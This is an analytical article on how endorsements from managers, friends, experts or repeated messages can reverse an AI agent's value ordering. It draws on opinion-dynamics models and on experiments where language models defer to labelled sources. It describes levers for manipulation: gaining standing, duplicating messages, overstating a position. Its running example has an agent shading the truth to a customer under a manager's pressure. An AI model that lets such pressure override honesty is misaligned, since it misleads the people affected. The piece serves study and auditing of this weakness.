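# How Pressure from Trusted or Powerful Sources Can Change an AI Agent's Value Priorities

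## Value orderings and reasons to count who endorses a value

An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a language model, that takes actions or makes decisions over several steps. It may answer a company's mail, handle its purchasing or bargain with other agents. In such work, values like honesty, loyalty and profit sometimes conflict, and the agent's actions then depend on which value it puts first. That ranking may depend partly on who endorses each value. If so, someone who gains standing with the agent could change the ranking without offering it a better reason.

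Suppose an agent handles correspondence for a small furniture maker, and a customer asks why her table is three weeks late. An employee forgot to order the wood. The manager has told the agent that loyalty to the team comes first. The employee, who chats with the agent daily and calls it a friend, says the same. The customer, a stranger, writes that honesty matters more than sparing anyone embarrassment. All of this is in the agent's context, which is everything the model reads before it answers, including instructions, conversation, documents and other agents' messages. Each of the three has given an endorsement, a signal that a person or agent supports a value or ranks it highly, without giving an argument for it. If the agent's reply to the customer changes when the names on the messages are swapped but the wording stays the same, the identity of the endorsers caused the change.

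The full claim is that an agent has some ordering of values, that endorsements change this ordering by different amounts depending on their source, and that a source can therefore reverse the order of two values just by gaining standing. No single published experiment appears to test all of this. Mathematical models of opinion change supply a mechanism, experiments on language models measure responses to sources and majorities, and work on groups of agents measures how far one member can sway the rest. The full claim is an inference from combining these lines of evidence, and it could fail at any point where they are combined.

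### Weights, orderings and margins

A formal definition of values makes the claim precise enough to check. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) defines a value system as a set of values, a set of alternatives, a table rating each alternative under each value, and a weight for each value. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Sorting the values by weight gives the value ordering, and the higher-ranked value prevails when two conflict. The margin between two values is the weight of one minus the weight of the other, and their order reverses when the margin changes sign. If the furniture maker's agent gives honesty a weight of 0.40, loyalty 0.35 and profit 0.25, honesty leads loyalty by 0.05, and moving 0.03 from honesty to loyalty reverses their order.

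Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate their definition with four friends who must choose between a private car and car sharing. The friends care about power (here, control over where one goes), tradition and safety. The second friend weights these values 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. On a scale from 1 to 7, he rates the private car 6, 3 and 3 on them, and car sharing 2, 5 and 5, partly because he thinks he drives badly. Turning these numbers into a choice requires a rule, usually a weighted sum. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) also uses this rule. The weighted sum is 3.6 for the private car and 4.4 for car sharing, so he chooses car sharing.

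If his weights change to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, safety still comes first, but the private car now scores 4.2 against 3.8, so he drives himself. A changed choice is therefore weak evidence that the ordering has changed, and much of the experimental literature measures choices.

Pressure can also change the ratings. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that members of a society nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much weight they give it. An agent under pressure may not separate meaning from weight so clearly. If the manager persuades it that leaving out the forgotten order is not really dishonest, the customer gets a less truthful answer even though the agent gives honesty as much weight as before.

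A ranking of values can also vary between settings without anything having gone wrong. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) treats the importance of a value as dependent on context, using a mutual-aid app as an example. A community of single mothers took fairness to mean balanced give and take. Volunteers supporting older people set the importance of that idea to zero, since the people they help rarely volunteer in return, and gave 0.9 to an equal division of work among the helpers. The weights differ because the communities' circumstances differ, not because of anyone's standing.

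### How endorsements get in

The most explicit way to count endorsements is to average the weights people give each value. With equal shares, the four friends' averages are 0.375 for safety and 0.35 for power, so safety ranks higher. Suppose instead that each friend gets a relationship weight, which is the share of attention an agent gives one source because of its closeness, authority, expertise or group membership. These shares add up to 1. If the third friend, who puts power first, gets more than one third and the other three split the rest evenly, power overtakes safety even though no one has changed their mind or said anything new.

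Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, applied equal shares to the US heart-allocation system. They asked 26 people from academic communities to each compare about 40 pairs of outcomes, then estimated how much weight each person gave to six goals. The mean weights were 0.37 for life years gained per donor, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, 0.12 for the share of patients transplanted within a year, 0.10 for transplants to biologically disadvantaged patients, 0.09 for transplants to socio-economically disadvantaged patients, and 0.04 for keeping transport distances short. Each person's fitted weights matched about three quarters of that person's answers to ten further questions, so the weights are a fair but imperfect summary.

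Each of the 26 participants can have a margin between two goals of anywhere from −1 to 1, so one participant can move the average margin by at most 2/26, or about 0.077. That is too little to close the gap of 0.09 between the top two goals. The two goals concerning disadvantaged patients, in the middle of the ordering, are only about 0.01 apart, so a single participant could erase the difference by shifting 0.13 of weight from one to the other.

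Giving everyone an equal share is also a choice, and Zilberstein and colleagues call the mean just one of many possible rules. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sets out, then criticises, a classical argument for weighted sums in general. By Harsanyi's theorem, if the individuals and the AI system all satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the system respects the individuals' unanimous preferences, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem does not specify the weights. *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (2026) gives each group an importance weight and states that no stakeholder can dominate unless that weight encodes higher authority. But in one version of the framework, influence also spreads through network links, so a well-connected group can gain influence that its official weight does not show. *The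 Last Vote* (2025) gives more explicit reasons for its weights. It scores seven kinds of stakeholder, from regulators to affected communities, on factors including expertise and impact, then converts the scores into shares with an exponential formula. One extra point multiplies a group's share relative to any other group's by about 2.7. Whoever assigns the expertise scores holds most of the power in such a scheme, but others can see the scores and dispute them. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) calls for transparency for this reason, warning that designers and owners may be overrepresented compared with users.

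Averaging also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the people who rate a model's outputs as strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study training in which people compare outputs and the model learns to produce what they prefer. They prove that, under one existing method, a single strategic rater can in the worst case make the result almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that matters to no one. But any method under which no rater can gain by misreporting achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the attainable welfare, where k is the number of raters. Taking the median of the raters' estimated weights partly avoids this limit, under extra assumptions about which policies are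 available.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes a moral graph, a set of links that each record that one value is wiser than another in a particular context. People judge the values against each other, and the method does no averaging and gives people no weights. One value is wiser than another if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other in that context, because the wiser value clarifies what was important in the other or balances it against other concerns.

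The case study involved 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot, about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son will not do his homework, or the weapons used by the January 6th rioters. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a good answer should attend to, asking about choices the person had actually made rather than accepting slogans, and summarized the interview on a card. Participants next read short generated stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. The graph gained a link where a majority agreed. It ended up with 85 values and 100 links, with one small cycle. Klingefjord and colleagues chose the top values with PageRank, an algorithm first built to rank web pages, which gives more weight to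 links from highly ranked items. If some participants judge A wiser than B and others judge D wiser than A, both judgements raise D's score.

This method still counts endorsers, but it doesn't weight them by personal ties. Participants' judgements connect values, and PageRank passes importance from one value to another, so a participant gains no weight by being someone's friend, manager or professor. Klingefjord and colleagues also reject using credentials, arguing that choosing experts in advance prevents new expertise from coming to light. They offer some evidence that relevant experience can influence the ranking without them. "Informed Autonomy", the value most common among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank ranking as more judgements came in, but fell slightly in a ranking by plain vote count.

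The case that the graph resists social pressure is weaker. The main evidence is that participants whose opening messages sounded ideological felt as well represented by their cards as everyone else did. This measures satisfaction, but testing resistance would require a deliberate campaign to shift the graph, and Klingefjord and colleagues leave malicious actors to later work. They also concede that the model writing the stories could sway the judgements. Participants judge the values through these stories, which are written to make each transition look like a plausible gain in wisdom.

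Most agents have neither a table of stakeholders nor a graph. A language model reads the messages from the manager, the friend and the stranger as one stretch of text, and any difference in how much each counts comes from habits learned in training. Some of those habits are present before anyone sends a message. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) reports an experiment in which two versions of the Llama model repeatedly ranked five stakeholders. The base version gave shareholders an average weight of 0.279, where equal treatment would be 0.200, and placed them first in 69% of samples. The version trained further to follow instructions reversed the hierarchy, but its ranking was no closer to equal treatment.

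Endorsements in the context then affect these starting points. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) describes a test of nine models, covering 972,000 responses, that used cues invoking expert endorsement or a majority without adding evidence about the question. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) reports that ratings of moral wrongness depend on who the user is. Because nobody designed these effects as a method of aggregation, they are harder to audit than a formula that contains a bad expertise score.

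### Why an endorser might count

An agent should consider who endorses a value, for at least four legitimate reasons. Each reason justifies giving the endorser a different amount of weight, and on different questions.

One reason to count who endorses a value is that the endorser may know more than the agent. The furniture maker's manager may know that the customer is in a legal dispute with the firm and that a careless sentence would cause harm the agent cannot foresee. Giving weight to an endorsement is legitimate when the source has a record of being right on this sort of question, the agent can verify the source's identity, and the endorsement stands in for reasons the agent cannot examine. Once the agent can examine those reasons, it should weigh them directly and give the endorsement less weight. This deference becomes exploitable when the agent accepts a claimed title as sufficient,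 or treats expertise in one field as expertise in another. A specialist in contract law knows what the firm may lawfully leave out, but has no obvious advantage over the customer in judging how much honesty matters. Repetition can also mislead the agent, since five messages that all trace back to one expert reflect only that expert's knowledge.

A person can have the right to decide while knowing very little, so entitlement is a separate reason to give someone's view more weight. For Osman and d'Inverno, whose view counts depends on the domain. The company behind an assistive robot may set its values in advance, a hospital may leave them to an elected board of medics, and the users of a mutual-aid app may vote. Such weight is legitimate when the office is real, the decision falls within it, and others have some way to contest the result. The manager may decide that the firm will refund late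 orders even when that costs money. It is far less clear that the office includes deciding what the customer may know about her own table. Someone can exploit this kind of authority by impersonating the person who holds the office or by claiming powers beyond it. Developers try to set the limits in advance with rules that rank operators (the businesses that deploy a model) and users. Authority also gives the agent a reason to act, but not necessarily a reason to value anything differently. An employee can carry out a policy while still thinking it mistaken.

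Another reason to count someone's endorsement is that they will bear the consequences. In the example, that is above all the customer, the only one of the three with no tie to the agent. Weighting by impact puts her first, whereas weighting by closeness would put her last. Her claim is legitimate in proportion to what she stands to lose, whether or not she writes in. A language model's context can therefore represent affected people poorly, because it contains messages only from those who wrote in. The transplant study has a milder version of this problem, since its 26 participants came from academic communities and it did not set out to sample patients waiting for hearts. People can exploit this reason by asserting a grievance that no one can check, or by being louder than others with as much at stake.

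Relationships can also create duties to friends, colleagues and people to whom one has made promises, and an agent acting for someone may inherit some of those duties. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested how six language models handle such ties, using 1,296 prompts in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. When asked whether people report the crime, the models shifted towards loyalty as the tie grew closer. The median reporting rate stayed above 0.9 in every model when the question was whether reporting is right. The models' statements about what they themselves would do were closer to their judgements of what is right than to their predictions about people.

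The closeness in those prompts is to the person whom the report would hurt. That is a fact about the situation, and it may well affect how much loyalty should count. Closeness to someone who merely recommends loyalty is different. The furniture maker's colleague is both the person who would be hurt and the person recommending loyalty. The agent may owe the colleague some tact, but that doesn't mean it should defer to the colleague's opinion about honesty. A relationship weight is legitimate as long as it governs how the agent treats the person. If it also gives that person influence over unrelated questions, anyone can gain that influence by being friendly for a few weeks.

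Refusing all such influence would not solve the problem. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* cites a 1950 survey of Americans in which 36% agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States. When a question about American journalists in the USSR came first, 73% agreed. Anyone who controls accidents such as question order can manipulate the values that depend on them. But the post argues that without some way to learn from contingent facts, the values remain underdetermined, and an agent trying to serve them would not know what to do. An agent that shut out every endorser would have a similar problem, and nobody could correct it.

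### Being convinced and going along

A distinction from social psychology cuts across these reasons. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) defines informational influence as accepting what another person says as evidence about reality, and normative influence as conforming to another's positive expectations, for example to win approval or avoid ridicule. The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A person may say things they don't believe in order to agree with others, or accept an opponent's word as evidence without wanting to please them.

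Their experiment shows how to separate them. New York University students matched the lengths of lines, an easy task, after learning the answers of three other participants, who were unanimously and plainly wrong on most trials. When the students sat behind partitions and answered by button, those who were not part of a group averaged 5.92 errors in the direction of the others' answers. Those who could win theatre tickets if their group made few errors averaged 12.47. Both sets of students had the same three answers to go on, so the extra errors are hard to explain as a response to better information, and each one lowered the group's chance of the prize. Committing to an answer beforehand greatly reduced such errors. In the face-to-face version, students who first wrote their own answer on a sheet that no one would collect averaged 1.67, against 7.08 for those who had not.

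Superior knowledge is the only one of the four reasons for counting an endorser that is informational in this sense. An agent that moves towards the manager's view because managers tend to know the business is treating the endorsement as evidence, perhaps wrongly. Whether a language model can want approval is an open question, but training that rewards answers people like could make it behave much as if it did. An experimenter can look for this behaviour by keeping the evidence constant and changing only who will see the reply.

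A further question is whether the change lasts after the pressure ends. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) reviews a model he had developed half a century earlier, with three processes of influence. In compliance, a person goes along to get a favourable reaction. In identification, the person adopts a view because it belongs to a valued relationship with its source. In internalisation, the view fits the person's own values and becomes part of them. Kelman wanted to identify the conditions under which change lasts and enters the value system, rather than being temporary and superficial. The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* links the type of influence to the depth of the change, with informational influence normally leading to private acceptance. That link may not hold for language models. A model may treat an expert's statement as evidence for one answer,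 yet be unaffected by it once the message is no longer in the context.

A value ordering alone does not show what process produced it. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, note that a person who puts career before relationships looks the same in a list of preferences whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. They want representations of value that separate changes the person would endorse on reflection from drift under pressure or manipulation. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) makes a related distinction in measurement, between mirroring, where a model expresses the values its user has expressed, and a measured shift in the model's choices when the direction of the same cue is reversed.

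A deployed model's parameters ordinarily stay fixed during a conversation, so a lasting change in an agent must persist in its context, its stored memory or its later training. Suppose the furniture maker's agent sends the customer an evasive reply after the manager's message. If it answers the next customer frankly once that message is gone, it was only complying with the manager. But if it goes on shielding colleagues in disputes the manager never mentioned, it may now rank loyalty above honesty, and whoever inspects the agent will need to know whether it changed because of a reason the manager gave or because of the manager's position.

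## How social influence can reverse an ordering

A manager's standing could reverse an agent's ordering of values through a simple weighted average. Sociologists and mathematicians have used averages to model social influence since the 1950s, mostly for groups of people. Each member has an opinion, expressed as a number, and moves part of the way towards the numbers that others express. The calculation leaves out the reasons behind an opinion, so it is useful for estimating how far endorsement alone could move an agent.

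### Averaging and the pull of the anchor

The DeGroot model, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, consists of repeated averaging. In each round, every member replaces their opinion with a weighted average of all the opinions in the group, including their own:

x_i(t+1) = w_i1·x_1(t) + w_i2·x_2(t) + … + w_in·x_n(t)

Here x_i(t) is member i's opinion in round t, and w_ij is the relationship weight, or share of attention, that i gives to j. If the opinions are value weights and the same shares apply to every value, the margins between values average in the same way as the weights.

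Suppose two agents disagree about whether honesty or loyalty matters more. The first has a margin of +0.2 in favour of honesty, and the second has a margin of −0.8, which favours loyalty. In each round, the first agent gives its own opinion a weight of 0.7 and the second's a weight of 0.3, while the second gives its own 0.9 and the first's 0.1. After one round their margins are −0.10 and −0.70, so the first agent now favours loyalty too. The gap between them shrinks by 40% every round, and they converge on −0.55. The second agent's starting opinion counts three times as much as the first's in that result, because the second agent gives a third as much weight to the other's opinion.

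Repeated averaging ends in full agreement whenever all members can influence one another, directly or through others, and at least one of them keeps some weight on their own opinion. Real groups often go on disagreeing. As *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) recounts, Friedkin and Johnsen introduced a version in the 1990s that allows for this, by adding a constant pull towards an anchor. Boudourides (2026), in *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks*, gives the update in a form equivalent to this:

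x_i(t+1) = λ_i·[w_i1·x_1(t) + … + w_in·x_n(t)] + (1 − λ_i)·x_i(0)

The number λ is the member's susceptibility. At λ = 1 the formula reduces to the DeGroot model, and at λ = 0 the member's opinion never changes. The anchor x_i(0) is usually the member's opinion before the discussion, though the *Tutorial* notes that it can also come from a source such as the media.

A language model has a natural candidate for an anchor. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, who report that the Friedkin–Johnsen model fits groups of language models closely, identify it with the tendencies a model has from training, its system prompt (the standing instructions for a deployed model), or a mixture of the two. They also divide the agent's own contribution into two parts. With s for the anchor, the update for one agent is:

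x(t+1) = γ·s + (1−γ)α·x(t) + (1−γ)(1−α)·[w_1·x_1(t) + … + w_n·x_n(t)]

Stubbornness, γ, is the share of the update that comes from the anchor. Inertia, α, is the share of the remainder that comes from the agent's current position. The rest comes from other sources, so the susceptibility is λ = (1−γ)(1−α). The anchor and the current position are the same in the first round, but the distinction between them matters a great deal later.

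### When two values change places

Let the agent start at its anchor with a margin of m in favour of honesty. Every other source shares that margin except one, which has the opposite margin, −M, and receives a share w of the agent's attention. The average margin among the sources is then (1−w)m − wM. The agent takes a fraction λ of its new margin from that average and 1−λ from its own starting point:

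new margin = (1−λ)m + λ[(1−w)m − wM] = m − λw(m+M)

The new margin is negative, and the two values change places, when

λw > m/(m+M)

The left side is the fraction of the agent's new position that comes from the opposing source. The right side depends only on how far apart the agent and the source are and how much of that distance the agent must cover before reaching zero. No term measures whether the opposing source has a better argument.

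Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent and two colleagues each give honesty a weight of 0.5, loyalty 0.3 and profit 0.2. A manager gives honesty 0.1, loyalty 0.9 and profit 0. Then m is 0.2, M is 0.8, and honesty and loyalty change places when λw exceeds 0.2. Let γ be 0.1 and α be 0.5, which makes λ equal to 0.45. The positions of the colleagues and manager stay fixed, like unchanged messages in a context.

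If the agent attends equally to all three, w is 1/3. Honesty falls to 0.44 and loyalty rises to 0.39, which leaves a margin of +0.05. The agent's priorities have shifted a long way, but honesty still ranks above loyalty. If the agent then learns that the third source is its manager and raises w to 0.6, honesty falls to 0.392, loyalty rises to 0.462, and the margin becomes −0.07. The ordering has reversed even though the manager has said the same thing in both cases. The reversal happens when w passes 0.44.

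Repetition can also give the manager's view more weight. If a second account repeats it and the agent divides its attention equally among the four messages, the loyalty side gets half and the margin is −0.025. With a third copy, that side gets three fifths, the same share it got from the manager's title in the previous case. If the agent recognised the copies and made them share a single source's attention, w would stay at 1/3 and honesty would stay ahead.

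A manager can also make a reversal easier by exaggerating. A manager who gave loyalty all the weight and honesty none would have a margin of −1, and the dividing line would fall from 0.44 to 0.37. A moderate manager who mirrored the agent's view by favouring loyalty by 0.2 could not reverse the order in one round, even with the agent's full attention. In a linear model, a source therefore has a reason to overstate its case, as the raters do in Kleine Buening and colleagues' analysis.

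### Repetition and the settled ordering

One round is a reasonable picture of an agent that reads its messages once and acts. Many agents work over longer periods and meet the same instructions again and again. To find where such an agent settles, set x(t+1) equal to x(t), call the result x*, and let S stand for the average position of the sources. Then

x*·[1 − (1−γ)α] = γ·s + λ·S

Dividing by the bracket gives a settled position made of two shares, one from the anchor and one from the sources. The sources' share is the long-run susceptibility:

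ψ = λ/[1 − (1−γ)α]

In the illustration, ψ is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, nearly twice the single-round susceptibility of 0.45. If the agent gives equal attention to the three sources, its margin falls from +0.20 to +0.05, −0.02, −0.05 and −0.06 over the first four rounds, and settles at about −0.07. The margin turns against honesty in the second round, although no source has gained standing, changed its position or offered an argument.

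This happens because the agent's original view makes up less and less of its current position. Its share is 55% after the first round and falls to 18%, the anchor's weight, by the end. The model gives an unchanged opinion the same weight on the fifth hearing as on the first, although an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from the repetition.

The condition for reversing a settled ordering has the same form as before, with ψ in place of λ. The table shows how much attention the manager needs for different starting margins if M stays at 0.8 and everyone else agrees with the agent.

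| Agent's starting margin | Share needed in one round | Share needed after many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | impossible | 0.61 |

Small margins are fragile because a small change is enough to reverse the ordering. The furniture maker's agent, with a margin of 0.05, would reverse honesty and loyalty after a single message from a source that receives about an eighth of its attention. A reversal is therefore a poor measure of how much influence occurred. In the first row a small influence is enough, whereas an agent that starts with a margin of 0.40 can lose most of it and still rank honesty first.

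The anchor keeps ψ below 1. If γ is zero, ψ equals 1 unless inertia is complete, and the agent's starting view eventually disappears from the result. In the illustration, the margin would settle at −0.13, the plain average of the three sources. Inertia only delays this. The order reverses in the second round with α at 0.5 and in the ninth with α at 0.9, so an observer who stopped after five rounds would wrongly conclude that the agent with α at 0.9 was robust.

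The outcome is worse if the colleagues are also agents without anchors, because each moves towards the others and only the manager's position never changes. Abedini and colleagues apply an old result of Friedkin and Johnsen to this case. Every agent in a connected group ends at the position of the one member who never moves, even if the others give that member little attention. Everyone's margin would therefore end at −0.8. If agents have anchors, whether a takeover happens also depends on the size and layout of the group.

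An agent that saves its conclusions can also lose its anchor gradually. Suppose the agent in the illustration ends one long conversation at −0.07 and records that as its own view. In the next conversation the same three sources move it to −0.12, and after several more it approaches −0.13, the value it would have reached with no anchor. An agent whose anchor lies in fixed parameters or an unchanging system prompt starts each conversation at +0.2.

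Chains of discussions can give a lone dissenter even more influence. Wang, Sennhed and colleagues (2026), in *Intransigence or compromise*, study groups in which the outcome of each discussion becomes every member's anchor in the next. In one example, five members attend equally to one another, and one starts with an opinion of 1 while the other four start at 0. If all five have a stubbornness of 0.1 throughout, they eventually agree on 1/5, the average of their starting opinions. If the group instead votes after each discussion, and any member too far from the median opinion refuses to move in the next one, the group agrees on 5/7. The dissenter starts with the same opinion and receives the same attention in both versions, but has more influence in the second because it refuses to compromise until the others have come close enough.

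### Tests on human groups

People do not necessarily behave as the formula predicts. *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (Friedkin, Jia and Bullo, 2016) tested it on 30 groups of four undergraduates at an American university. Each group discussed 15 dilemmas, which asked how confident a person should be of success before choosing a risky option with a high payoff over a safer one with a low payoff. Participants wrote down a percentage in private, discussed the question until their opinions settled, and gave a final percentage. Each participant then divided 100 points among the four members, including themselves, to show how much each member had influenced their view.

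The researchers put the initial opinions and the reported influence into the Friedkin–Johnsen formula and adjusted nothing to improve the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual final opinions was 0.872, but almost any theory would produce a high correlation if people barely changed their opinions. The correlation between predicted and actual *changes* of opinion is more informative. It was 0.811, which corresponds to about two thirds of the variation in those changes. The results also support including the anchor in the model, because 37% of the 450 discussions ended without agreement, which could not happen in a connected group if people only averaged their opinions repeatedly.

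The model's predictions also had a systematic error. When Friedkin and colleagues added people's initial opinions to a regression that already contained those predictions, the coefficient on initial opinions was −0.28, which suggests that participants moved further from their starting points than the model predicted.

The test's main weakness is that participants reported influence after the discussion. Someone who has just adopted a colleague's view may give him points for that reason. The result therefore supports the idea that opinions combine roughly as a weighted average, but it is weaker evidence that measuring each person's share of influence beforehand would predict the outcome. With a language model, an experimenter can at least estimate the shares from one set of questions and test them on another.

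*Group dynamics on multidimensional object threat appraisals* (Friedkin, Proskurnikov and Bullo, 2021) came closer to testing reversals. People in groups of three or four rated Russia, North Korea and pictures of nine animals on three dimensions of threat, such as the ability to do harm and signs of aggression. They rated alone first, then again after a group discussion. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to +1, so that a rating could change sign, much as a margin does. Ratings changed sign in 6.5% of 3,882 cases, and the model's condition for a change of sign held in every one of them.

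That perfect score is much less impressive than it looks because the condition could not have failed. The researchers did not measure susceptibility independently, but calculated it by dividing how far a person had moved by how far that person would have had to move to reach their own weighted average of the group's final ratings. Putting this number back into the model's equation gives the person's actual final rating, including its sign. The same circularity explains much of a second result, an R² of 0.995 (where 1 is a perfect fit) in groups with at least one member who was not fully open to influence.

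When every member was fully open, the calculated susceptibilities no longer determined where the group would settle, and the prediction depended on the influence people reported. For these groups, R² fell to 0.504. Friedkin and colleagues point out that errors in the reported shares of influence matter far more in such groups.

Other results in the study could have contradicted the model, but most did not. Final ratings stayed within the range of the group's initial ratings 98% of the time. In 86% of cases, people moved towards their own weighted average of the group's final ratings without overshooting it, or stayed put when the model predicted they would. Averaging with an anchor is therefore a good first approximation for people. However, nobody in these experiments ranked values. The non-circular tests covered the size and direction of changes and included no independent prediction of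 when a sign would change.

### Values that depend on one another

So far, the values have shared the same sources of influence but otherwise moved independently. An agent's views are usually more connected. For example, it may rank honesty above loyalty partly because it believes customers are better off knowing the truth. *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2015) extends the Friedkin–Johnsen model to cases like this, where a person who changes position on one issue has to adjust others to stay consistent.

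The extension adds a second table of numbers, C, for how much each of a person's positions depends on that person's other positions. At each round, members combine the positions they hear, weighted by their attention shares, and adjust the result using C before adding the pull of the anchor. If the issues are independent, C has no effect and the extension reduces to the ordinary model.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent rates its agreement with two claims on a scale from 0 to 1. It gives 0.2 to both "this customer gains nothing from the truth" and "loyalty comes before honesty here", and its second rating depends 80% on its first. A source with 45% of the weight in the agent's update rates the first claim 0.9 and agrees with the agent on the second. The agent's rating of the loyalty claim then rises to 0.45, even though the source never endorsed that claim. It would have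 stayed at 0.2 if the two ratings were not linked. A safeguard that looked only for messages about loyalty would miss the cause.

The best-known application is to American opinion on the invasion of Iraq. *Network science on belief system dynamics under logic constraints* (Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2016) models beliefs about three statements: that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, that these were a real and present danger, and that a preemptive invasion would be just. In the simulation, people begin almost certain that the first is true, unsure about the second and almost certain that the third is false. If the statements are independent, the population reaches a consensus on each separately and rejects the invasion. If the second and third depend entirely on the first, as Colin Powell presented them in his speech to the UN Security Council, the population comes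 to accept all three. Later evidence that the first is false then also lowers belief in the other two.

A small group of determined sceptics can have the same effect without any evidence. When Friedkin and colleagues added a faction that kept its certainty at 0.10 on all three statements, everyone else eventually joined it because they were fully open to influence. In another simulation, six policymakers all started out thinking the war unjust. Three of them thought the justice of the war followed from the existence of the weapons, and three did not. The others gave most of their attention to one member of the first camp, and the whole group soon adopted a conclusion that fitted that camp's reasoning.

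These simulations were chosen to resemble events, so they do not show that opinion in 2003 changed by this mechanism. The animal and country ratings are a reason for caution about strong links between dimensions, because people often changed their rating on one dimension and left another unchanged. The model allows for this by giving each person a separate susceptibility for each dimension. If an agent's susceptibility also differs between values, the simple reversal condition no longer applies. In the first illustration, an agent that did not move on honesty but remained open to influence on loyalty would finish the round with honesty at 0.5 and loyalty at 0.462, so honesty would stay ahead even with the manager's share at 0.6.

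Applying the extension to value weights also raises a technical difficulty. The weights must add up to 1, but applying C can change their sum unless each of its columns also adds up to 1. Otherwise, the weights need rescaling after each round, which preserves their order but changes every margin between them.

### Where the model may mislead

The model's response is linear, so doubling a source's share doubles its effect in a round, and a more extreme position always shifts the agent more. *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) surveys several alternatives. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, members average only the opinions that are close enough to their own, so an agent might ignore the manager's −0.8 but follow a manager who said −0.1. In a majority model, members adopt whichever of two opinions most of their neighbours hold and keep their own in a tie. Such an agent would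 not move if one copy of the manager's message made the count two against two, but a second copy would reverse its ordering. Threshold responses like this would make an agent look immune to pressure until shortly before its ordering reversed.

The model also treats attention as fixed, whereas people's attention changes with experience. Over the 15 dilemmas in the undergraduate experiment, participants whose opinions had counted for more in earlier discussions became less open to influence in later ones, whatever the subject, and the effect grew as the series went on. For language models, Abedini and colleagues warn that fixed shares of attention leave out differences in verbosity, rhetoric and persuasiveness. An agent may give a long, confident message a larger share while reading it. If so, w depends partly on the wording, and an experimenter who changes only the sender's name will miss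 part of w.

Finally, the model treats positions as numbers, but few endorsements contain any. A manager who writes that loyalty comes first has not said whether the margin is 0.1 or 0.8, and the reversal condition gives very different results for the two. Researchers would have to infer M from how the agent interprets the message. The numbers also don't show whether an agent gave a source more weight because it checked the source's reasoning or because it noticed a job title. Nor does the model explain why an agent would give 0.6 of its attention to its manager and 0.2 to a stranger. Those shares can be measured only by experiments that keep a message the same and change its apparent sender.

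## Which sources language models give more weight

An experiment can compare how much weight a language model gives different sources by changing only the label on a message. In the averaging model, an opposing source moves the agent's margin by λw(m+M), where m is the agent's margin and M is the source's opposing margin. If the question and the message stay the same, m and M should too, so if two labels move the margin by different amounts, the difference must come from λw. An experiment with one source cannot separate λ from w, but one with two sources that disagree can at least show which has the larger share.

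### Experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, ran a simple version of this test on four models: Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. The models answered 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three collections. BoolQ tests reading comprehension, StrategyQA requires several steps of reasoning, and ETHICS asks for moral judgements. A line at the end of each prompt reported, without giving reasons, that one to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. The reported answer was chosen at random, so it was right about half the time whichever group was named and gave no information about which answer was correct.

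When nine sources gave the wrong answer to a BoolQ question, the models gave the same answer 36.5% of the time if the prompt called the sources experts, and 16.0% of the time if it called them language models. The figures were 39.0% and 15.5% on StrategyQA, and 63.9% and 38.7% on ETHICS. Calling the sources friends had about the same effect as calling them language models, within two percentage points on every dataset.

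These percentages overstate the sources' influence, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer and a model may choose it unprompted. With no sources, the four models got 10% to 12% of the BoolQ questions wrong, so most of the 16.0% error rate for other language models would have occurred anyway. Nine mistaken experts, however, roughly tripled the error rate. The gaps between labels are not inflated in this way, because the questions were equally hard under each label. Those gaps were 21, 24 and 25 points, and the largest was on moral judgement, where it is least clear what an expert would know that the model does not.

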